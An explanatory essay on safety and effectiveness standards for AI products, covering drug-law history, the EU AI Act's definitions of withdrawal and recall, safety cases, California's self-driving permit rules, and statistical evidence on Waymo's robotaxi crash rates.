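# Safe and effective AI systems, and when to withdraw them from the market

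## What do "safe", "effective", "withdrawal" and "recall" mean for an AI system?

"Safe and effective" is the US legal standard for new medicines and for medical devices. In 2022 the White House applied the same words to artificial intelligence (AI). They matter most for AI products that can hurt someone, such as self-driving cars, hospital diagnostic software, talking toys and chatbots that give medical advice. Such a product is safe if its risk of causing injury is acceptable for the use its developer offers it for, and effective if it delivers the promised benefit in real use. If it is unsafe or ineffective, the developer may have to warn users, repair the product or limit where it runs. In the worst case the developer must stop supplying it and take back or switch off the copies already in use. These last steps are called withdrawal and recall, but the two words have different meanings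 in Europe and the United States, and even two US government agencies use them differently.

### From drug law to AI

Congress added "safe" and "effective" to drug law 24 years apart. Under the first federal drug law, of 1906, a seller needed no permission and submitted no evidence, and the government had to prove a label false before it could take a drug off the market. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), a history from the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how badly this worked. After officials seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims of effectiveness. Congress then banned fraudulent claims, but prosecutors had to show that the seller knew the product was useless. A former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes treatment won his case even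 though the government brought his customers' death certificates to court.

The deaths of 107 people from a toxic ingredient in a medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, led Congress to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The Act required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, but not that it worked. If the FDA took no action within 60 days, the drug could go on sale.

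The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which President Kennedy signed on October 10, 1962, closed both gaps. Manufacturers now needed substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective for its intended use, and the FDA had to approve each drug explicitly. Oddly, a safety disaster prompted the reform. Thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, had caused thousands of malformed births in Western Europe, and an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market. The explanation is partly political, since Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on the poor evidence behind drug claims, and thalidomide gave Congress an opportunity to act. The FDA's own history gives a better reason: "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". Nearly every medicine carries some risk, and a patient who takes a useless one accepts that risk without any benefit, perhaps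 while going without a treatment that works.

Medical device law also uses "safe" and "effective", and it makes the trade-off explicit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA weighs a device's probable benefit against the probable injury or illness from its use. The standard is "reasonable assurance", which is much less than certainty. The FDA considers a device effective if it has the effect its maker claims under the conditions of use on its label. Both judgments therefore apply to a particular use, so a device can be judged safe and effective for one group of patients but not for another.

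The phrase "safe and effective" reached AI in October 2022 with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that sets out five protections for people affected by automated systems. The launch speech described the first: "the systems you use should work; they should be safe and effective" (White House remarks). The Blueprint asks developers to test a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and accept that the results may lead them to withhold it or take it out of use. Testing can protect people only if it can lead to such a decision, and this clause is the part of the Blueprint closest to drug law.

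The Blueprint was never binding. Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a law firm's briefing, quotes the disclaimer on the Blueprint's opening page, which states that the document "does not require compliance with the principles described herein". The Blueprint also states that some of its protections would need new laws. Developers broke no rule by ignoring it, whereas drug companies must meet the 1962 requirements to sell a drug lawfully. The Blueprint is now archived, and the White House pages that explain it carry a banner describing them as historical material "frozen in time". Binding rules for AI products have to come from other sources, chiefly the laws on vehicles, medical devices and consumer products.

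### A tool can fail on one count and pass on the other

One of the Blueprint's examples is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. An independent study then found that it predicted sepsis less well than its designer claimed and that its false alarms wore out the staff, a problem known as alert fatigue. The software doesn't give drugs or touch patients, so its basic failure was that it was ineffective. But it may also have caused harm, because nurses who have learned to ignore an alarm may ignore a true one. In this respect, the FDA's maxim about drugs applies quite well to software.

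Thalidomide is the reverse case, a sedative that worked but caused severe birth defects. The nearest parallel among AI products is a self-driving taxi, which can take thousands of passengers where they want to go and still endanger some of them. In June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles. According to ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), the driving software could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed zones. The cars worked as taxis, but this fault created a crash hazard.

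What the law can do about a faulty product depends partly on the type of failure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects in the United States, deals only with safety. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners, describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design. A broken radio does not count. The definition does not depend on a vehicle's overall safety record, so a robotaxi that crashes less often than human drivers do can still have a safety defect.

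### From a warning to a recall

The mildest response is a warning, which informs users without changing the product. A software update goes further and changes how the product behaves while people keep using it. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a software recall because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*).

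Scope restriction keeps a system running except in places, in conditions or with users that make it dangerous. A robotaxi company with a freeway problem can limit its cars to city streets, as Waymo appeared to do during the June recall, when it said service continued "as normal on surface streets in all cities". Rollback replaces a new version with an earlier one, and the Blueprint's technical companion says developers should keep a working version in reserve for this purpose. Rollback helps only if the update introduced the fault, because otherwise the earlier version has it too.

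Disabling switches off a feature, or the whole system, in copies that people already have. In the essay *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Smith (2024) describes a carmaker's options when it discovers a defective feature: turn it off entirely, put it into a reduced "limp-home" mode, or leave it available until a fix is ready. Withdrawal stops further supply but need not affect copies already in use. Recall is a formal process to repair, disable or take back those copies.

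This order runs roughly from least to most disruptive, but exceptions are easy to find. Some Volvo hybrids and electric cars could lose their brakes entirely while going downhill, so Volvo told owners not to drive them until they had installed new software. NHTSA urged owners to complete the "over-the-air safety recall" at once. The warning not to drive burdened owners more than the repair did. A withdrawal would not have burdened them at all, because it would only have stopped further sales of the cars.

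### What withdrawal and recall mean in law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall most clearly. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a reprint of the Act with an introduction, Smuha (2025) describes it as essentially product safety legislation. Article 3 separates the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system from deployers to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Suppose a company has sold faulty triage software to one hospital and is about to sell it to a second. Withdrawal would protect patients at the second hospital, but protecting those at the first would require a recall.

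The Act does not count someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so its definition of recall, read literally, does not cover taking a talking toy back from a family. However, the Act leaves the EU's other product safety rules in force.

US vehicle law uses "recall" more broadly. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard, must notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the problem free of charge, by repair, replacement or refund. The owner doesn't necessarily have to take the car to a garage. Smith concludes that a carmaker that fixes a software fault by sending new software over a mobile connection has still conducted a recall, which he calls "virtual" rather than "physical". An update that merely improves a car that is already reasonably safe is not a recall. Virtual recalls are now routine. NHTSA's *2025 Annual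 Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that recalls with a partly or wholly over-the-air fix covered 4.4 million vehicles, about 15% of the 29.3 million recalled that year.

InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* quotes Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complaining that the terminology was "outdated & inaccurate" for a small software update to 1.1 million cars. The word can be confusing, since readers can't tell from a headline about thousands of recalled robotaxis whether any of them stopped driving. But Smith has the better argument, that an easy fix does not make the danger less serious. The label also has legal consequences. Bloomberg Law's *Over the Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers* lists a public notice, progress reports and a first-class letter to every owner, even when the letter arrives after the fix. Automated driving is not exempt.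 In 2016 NHTSA took the position that a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a safety defect if it poses an unreasonable risk.

The FDA has a third set of definitions. Under FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. A correction can be a repair, a new label or an inspection on the spot. A recalled artificial hip, for example, is not necessarily taken out of the patient, according to FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* The FDA uses "market withdrawal" for action over a minor violation or none at all, such as routine stock rotation, whereas in EU law "withdrawal" means keeping a product off the market.

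### How AI differs from other products

All these terms were developed for manufactured goods, and they fit AI systems less well in several ways. One is that much of an AI system's behavior comes from data. Developers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing a rule for every situation. The model then computes its response to each new input. An engineer can point to a cracked wheel, but when a car misreads a ramp closure, there may be no faulty line of code to find, and retraining the model to handle ramps can change what it does elsewhere. The data can also introduce faults. The Blueprint describes a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighborhoods they already visited regularly, because it drew on records of earlier arrests and on its own past predictions.

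AI products also change after sale. Providers update them, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt while in use. Even a system that hasn't changed can perform worse when conditions change, such as when roads close or a hospital admits different patients. Safety evidence therefore applies to a particular version under particular conditions. The Act calls an unplanned change after sale a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

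A company selling physical goods may know that some units are faulty without knowing which, and the FDA notes that the company may then recall a whole lot or product line. By contrast, according to NHTSA, every robotaxi in Waymo's recall had the fault. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so replacing one with another doesn't help, but one correct diagnosis and one good repair can serve the entire fleet.

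Remote repair makes that practical. Ordinary recalls leave many vehicles unrepaired because cars change owners and recall letters get lost. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the average completion rate at 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. Smith expects virtual recalls to come close to 100%, but that figure would count installed updates, which may not fix the fault. A bad update can also reach every car as fast as a good one. Smith argues that carmakers used to have weeks to decide what to do about a defect and may now have seconds. That time includes deciding how much to test the fix before sending it out.

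## What must a developer do before releasing a system?

Before releasing an AI system, a developer should be able to say what the system is for, what could go wrong, and why the remaining danger is acceptable. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights gives the fullest list of steps. The EU's AI Act makes many of these steps compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a framework for any organization that builds or uses AI. California's rules for self-driving vehicles, which the state rewrote in April 2026, require developers to take similar steps to get a permit.

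These texts differ more in legal force than in content. Like the Blueprint, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The AI Act is law, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Of these texts, only California's rules can stop a developer from releasing a product as of late 2026.

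### From intended use to a list of hazards

Under the White House Blueprint, developers should first consult subject experts and the people a system will affect, while the design can still change. They should write down the concerns they hear and reconsider the system in light of them. These consultations may be confidential before a commercial launch. In one of the Blueprint's examples, a company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers on road safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses. Any of those drivers could probably have predicted this problem if consulted. The AI Act's article on risk management has no consultation step, so the Blueprint is more demanding on this point, although it has no legal force.

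The developer also has to state the intended use. *Article 13*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, covers the instructions that must come with a high-risk system, including its intended purpose, limitations and level of accuracy. A narrow statement makes safety easier to show, because a company that offers a skin-cancer detector only for adults needn't prove that it works on children. The narrow statement also gives the company an excuse if a doctor uses the detector on a child.

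The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a system's intended use, and to evaluate those that could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. After sale, the provider must add any risks that its monitoring reveals.

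The Blueprint extends the search for hazards to include deliberate abuse and harm to people who never chose to use the product. One company sold a device for finding lost belongings, and stalkers used it to follow their victims. The company later added phone alerts and made the device sound occasionally, but not every phone could receive the alerts. A hazard list that covered only customers would have missed these victims.

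This step is much harder for a chatbot. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a working paper by Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), points out that a single generative model can write code, answer questions and produce images, which gives users many more ways to cause harm. The paper calls for developers to consider all potential uses before release, which is hardly possible for a product that will discuss almost anything. A developer can at least work through the dangerous subjects, such as drug doses and self-harm, but will probably miss some.

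Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes risks that no redesign or warning could reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the product.

### Reducing the danger and keeping a way to stop

The AI Act sets an order for dealing with hazards. The provider first removes or reduces a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. It then adds controls for what it can't remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If a talking toy might explain to a child how to light a match, the designer would first try to build a toy that cannot discuss the subject, then add a filter for any answers that get through, and rely on a printed warning last. The order matters because a company in a hurry may be tempted to start with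 the warning, which costs almost nothing but works only if someone reads it.

Some hazards come from the data. According to the White House, developers should be able to explain why each kind of data is relevant to the task, and a historical link with the outcome isn't enough. They should also keep track of data generated by another model, since a system could be trained on that model's errors. *Obligations on providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that Article 10 of the AI Act requires relevant and representative data. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

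The provider must also build in a way for people to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

NIST's framework has four functions. "Govern" concerns the whole organization, while "map", "measure" and "manage" apply to the risks of a particular system. Under "manage", an organization should have a working way to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes don't fit its intended use, and should assign people to do it. This covers more than a stop button, which an operator presses when something goes visibly wrong. For example, a hospital might deactivate a sepsis model because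 months of alarms haven't helped anyone. NIST's framework is voluntary, but the AI Act will require a stop button.

### Testing against human performance

Under the Blueprint, test conditions should mirror real use as closely as possible, and a new site may need new tests. Testing should also account for the people who operate the system. A sepsis model might look accurate on old patient records, but those records can't show whether tired nurses will respond to its alarms. Oesterling and colleagues add that ordinary tests can miss inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool the system, as well as conditions unlike those in its training data. A self-driving car, for example, could encounter a defaced road sign, or snow when its training data had none.

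The developer then compares the results with the procedure already in place. The White House treats existing human performance as the baseline a system should meet before release and the minimum it should maintain while in use. By this standard, a model that catches six in ten sepsis cases should not replace nurses who catch eight in ten without software. The baseline is harder to define for driving, where "human performance" could mean that of the average driver, with drunk drivers included in the average, or that of a sober and attentive driver.

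The AI Act has no such baseline. Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to decide that a disappointing result is good enough. But the provider chooses the threshold and could set it below human performance. The Blueprint doesn't call for a threshold set in advance. Fixing a threshold before testing and basing it on human performance would make a better test than either text requires.

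Like the Blueprint, NIST's framework allows testing to end in a refusal to release the system, because its "manage" function includes a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. This matters because a company that has announced a launch date can easily treat testing as a search for things to fix by that date. The AI Act has a similar effect, though less directly, by barring providers from selling a high-risk system unless the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

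### Outside evaluation and responsibility

The White House's Blueprint and the AI Act differ most over who checks the developer's work. The White House wants researchers, journalists, auditors and other outsiders to have access to the release-ready version, and developers shouldn't be able to revoke that access without a good reason. It also wants developers to report their test results in plain language, with error rates for each demographic group.

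Most providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act will assess their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, in the wording before the July 2026 amendments, a provider of hiring or education software follows an internal procedure with no outside body. Some biometric systems need an independent assessor. AI in products already regulated by EU safety law goes through that law's checks. The Commission may extend outside assessment to more systems later, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors. For now, the strongest demand for independent scrutiny is in a non-binding document.

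The Blueprint also asks developers to plan how they will monitor the system throughout its life after release, and to check whether its predictions were right, since an operator's impression may be wrong. The person responsible should be senior enough to order a quick rollback. Developers should choose that person before release because, as Smith warns, a carmaker may have only seconds to respond to a defect.

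The AI Act requires a provider's quality management system to include test procedures, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and an "accountability framework" for managers and staff, according to the European Commission's *Article 17*. A small company may do this on a smaller scale, but must still provide the level of protection the Act requires. High-risk systems must also record logs automatically, and these must be kept for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing. The logs may later show whether a fault was present from the start. A European standard for such quality systems, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body.

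### How a safety case works and how it fails

A safety case organizes the hazard lists, test results and procedures from these steps into an argument that someone else can check. It starts with a claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, call for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a self-driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

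Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on freeways. Its main claim might be that the cars pose no unreasonable risk on certain freeways in dry weather. It could argue that this is true if the cars recognize everything that can block a lane, stop safely when a sensor fails, and get help from remote staff quickly enough. The company would support the first point with track tests, simulations and supervised driving, the second by switching off sensors during tests, and the third with measured response times.

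All of that evidence can be sound while the main claim is false. If the company's list of things that block a lane leaves out closed ramps, which Waymo's cars failed to recognize, no test will cover them. Evidence from an earlier software version or a city with different roads may not apply to the planned release. The people making the case also usually work for the company that wants to release the product, so they may look harder for evidence that supports the claim than for evidence against it.

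In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as a form-filling exercise and missed the danger that destroyed the plane.

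### California's permits for self-driving vehicles

Cars fall largely outside the AI Act's high-risk articles because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle law, so California is a better example of these steps for a self-driving car. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, and only then apply to offer a commercial service. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, so a driverless taxi needs at least 100,000 test miles in total, and a driverless truck needs at least a million.

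Under the testing rules, vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles per phase. A truck manufacturer must drive at least 100,000 of its first 500,000 miles in California and may drive the rest elsewhere. The miles must cover the whole operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and hours for which the company designed the system. Before road testing, the company must test under controlled conditions that simulate that domain. It may carry members of the public during road tests but may not charge them.

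A 50,000-mile test can reveal frequent faults, but it can't show that a vehicle will rarely kill anyone. An average American drives that far in about four years, usually without a serious crash. The developer therefore has to use the safety case to show that deaths will be rare.

The California DMV requires the safety case to describe five kinds of evidence. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part breaks. Safety of the intended function concerns dangers that arise when every part works as designed, such as low sun blinding a camera. The other three are cybersecurity, operational safety and "artificial intelligence safety", which covers risks peculiar to machine learning. The case must also address 14 core elements, including the expected use of the vehicles, crash response and misuse by passengers. For remote assistance, another of these elements, the company must give the average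 and maximum communication delay between the vehicle and its remote staff. A company that considers an element irrelevant must explain why.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the conditions for commercial service. The applicant must submit its safety case and a year of records on collisions and hard braking. For driverless vehicles, it must also report immobilizations, in which a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver or a tow. It must certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and describe how a vehicle comes to a controlled stop after a failure, if possible away from moving traffic. The DMV approves the application if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and it may consult outside experts about the safety case. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate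 requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

A permit covers only the operation the company described. If the company wants to add a new area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or run at different hours, it must update its safety case and apply again. For light vehicles, it also needs another 25,000 test miles. A new version of the driving software isn't on the list of changes that require a new application, which is a real weakness given how much an update can change. The DMV does expect companies to keep refining their safety cases throughout a system's life. The AI Act is stricter on paper. It requires a new assessment for a substantial modification, although it allows a system that keeps learning to change in ways its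 provider specified in the first assessment.

### Do these standards only reward paperwork?

A developer could complete every step described here and still release a dangerous product, just as the Nimrod was dangerous despite its safety paperwork. The standards also leave their most important term undefined. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk that is, and in most cases the provider judges its own product. California doesn't put a number on "unreasonable risk" either.

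California's regulators accept part of this criticism. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules acknowledges that no single standard covers all of automated driving safety. Companies therefore choose and explain their own standards and methods. They also describe how their evidence supports the safety case instead of submitting all of it, because it may be long and highly technical. Asking for a description is understandable for a department with limited staff, but a well-written one can make weak evidence look strong.

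*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes making "acceptable" more specific by linking the Act's wording to a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, this means that a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. But it lets a regulator ask what else the developer could have done and what it would have cost, and a company that had left out a cheap safeguard would find it hard to justify that decision.

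The main reply to the critics is that these standards make a developer commit to a claim that can later prove false. One car driving into a closed freeway ramp counts against a statement that the cars recognize closed ramps, while no number of crashes would contradict "Safety is our priority." In California, the person who completes a plan or report for a deployment application signs it under penalty of perjury, and the DMV may suspend a permit immediately if the manufacturer has misrepresented anything related to safety.

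I find this reply convincing for California and less so for the AI Act.

In California, a regulator reads the claim before release and receives reports of crashes and system failures afterwards. Under the AI Act, most providers will set their own thresholds and assess themselves, so the authorities may not see a false claim until an accident gives them a reason to ask for it. The claim must also be precise. A regulator should return an application that says only that the system "performs safely under normal conditions", because the company could then blame almost any accident on abnormal conditions.

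## How much evidence shows that a system is safe and that it works?

How much evidence a developer needs depends mostly on how rare the harm is. A hospital can find out within weeks whether a software alarm goes off too often, because it goes off every day. A robotaxi company needs longer to find out whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death. Injuries are more common, so the company can have strong evidence about them while it still has very little about deaths.

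### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tries triage software on 300 patients and it harms none of them. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, since a fault that hurts one patient in 1,000 would probably not show up among 300. According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if no harm occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the hospital, that is 3/300, or one patient in 100.

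The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of harm in one trial. The chance of getting through one trial without harm is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. A higher rate is possible, but it would produce a clean record less than one time in 20.

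California requires at least 100,000 test miles for a driverless taxi, which is too few to show that the car is as safe as a human driver. Even if nobody is hurt in those miles, the car's true rate could plausibly be as high as 30 injury crashes per million miles. That is about eight times the rate of 3.8 per million that Waymo estimates for human drivers on the city streets where it operates.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so a thousand trips down the same dry street provide little evidence of how a car handles snow.

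### Have robotaxis driven far enough to compare deaths?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles.

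Measuring the death rate takes far longer than putting a limit on it. To know the rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the count: (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

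The death rate has hardly changed since. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, so the requirement is now about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in winter than later in the year.

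By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance required. In March they were covering more than 4 million miles a week, according to EVWire, so the total had probably passed 350 million by early December. Waymo accumulated these miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence arrived after release, as Kalra and Paddock expected. A new competitor would have to gather all of its own evidence.

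This doesn't show that Waymo has matched human drivers on deaths. The calculation allows no deaths, even those that another driver causes, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Its figures imply three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. If one was fatal, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the required mileage rises to about 430 million miles. If two were fatal, it rises to about 570 million. If all three were fatal, Waymo's rate would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the national death rate.

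The national rate is also an imperfect comparison. It includes freeways, rural highways and motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a company that owns one of the cars in a fatal two-car crash counts the whole death against its own miles. This makes the national rate too strict a test for a small fleet. The subtitle of Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), "We Don't Know", is therefore still a fair answer on deaths.

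### Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers'

Injuries happen often enough to support a much firmer answer. Waymo's comparison through June 2026 covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
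| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The human baseline comes from police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

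Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals on its charts, and its published figures are enough for a rough check of them. The figures imply 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 85% for the reduction. For serious crashes, with three where 58 were expected, the interval is about 85% to 99%. These intervals don't cover errors in the estimate for human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to calculate the uncertainty in its correction for unreported crashes.

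The biggest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, and other drivers probably cause most of the remaining ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyzes federal crash reports from every US operator and finds that driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle from behind.

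Waymo's own employees produced these comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. Journal reviewers have examined the method, and anyone can download the underlying data, but for years few outsiders used the data. A defender of the results told The Argument, for its article *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, that the work would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo", but that nobody else had done it.

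The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an analysis of Waymo's crashes in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

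This study is independent, but it relies on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by operators. Jang found that these descriptions often leave out facts recorded elsewhere on the same form. In nearly half of the crashes for which the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention police or anything else that would make the crash seem worth reporting. Researchers who rely on the descriptions may therefore count too few of the companies' crashes.

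The two comparisons also differ for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in any city, while IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. In Austin, where IIHS had little data, it found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes over an earlier period, so the figures needn't match, but much of the difference probably comes from the baselines. Waymo's injury rate varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether San Francisco is one of Waymo's weakest cities or its strongest. Waymo's overall advantage is well established, but its exact size remains uncertain.

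None of this applies to other robotaxi companies, which must report crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that researchers can't calculate a crash rate without mileage. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, but that count alone doesn't show whether Zoox's safety record is good or bad.

### Is the average driver the right baseline?

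The most common criticism of these comparisons is that the average includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard from Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving safety. He would compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. It has made stricter comparisons elsewhere. It tests whether its cars avoid collisions as well as a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and attentive would. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

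A rough calculation suggests that drunk driving explains only part of the gap. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same share of serious-injury crashes were removed from the human baseline, with no reduction in miles driven, human drivers would still have had about 34 serious crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's three.

Koopman's objection is partly about something that no average can measure. After a Waymo car was in a crash near a school in Santa Monica, he focused on whether it had been driving cautiously enough for a chaotic drop-off, regardless of how fast it reacted. A company can have an excellent injury rate even if its cars aren't cautious enough in such conditions, and whether that rate excuses the fault is a separate question.

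Another criticism is that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the gap, which is a serious problem for comparisons of injuries. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

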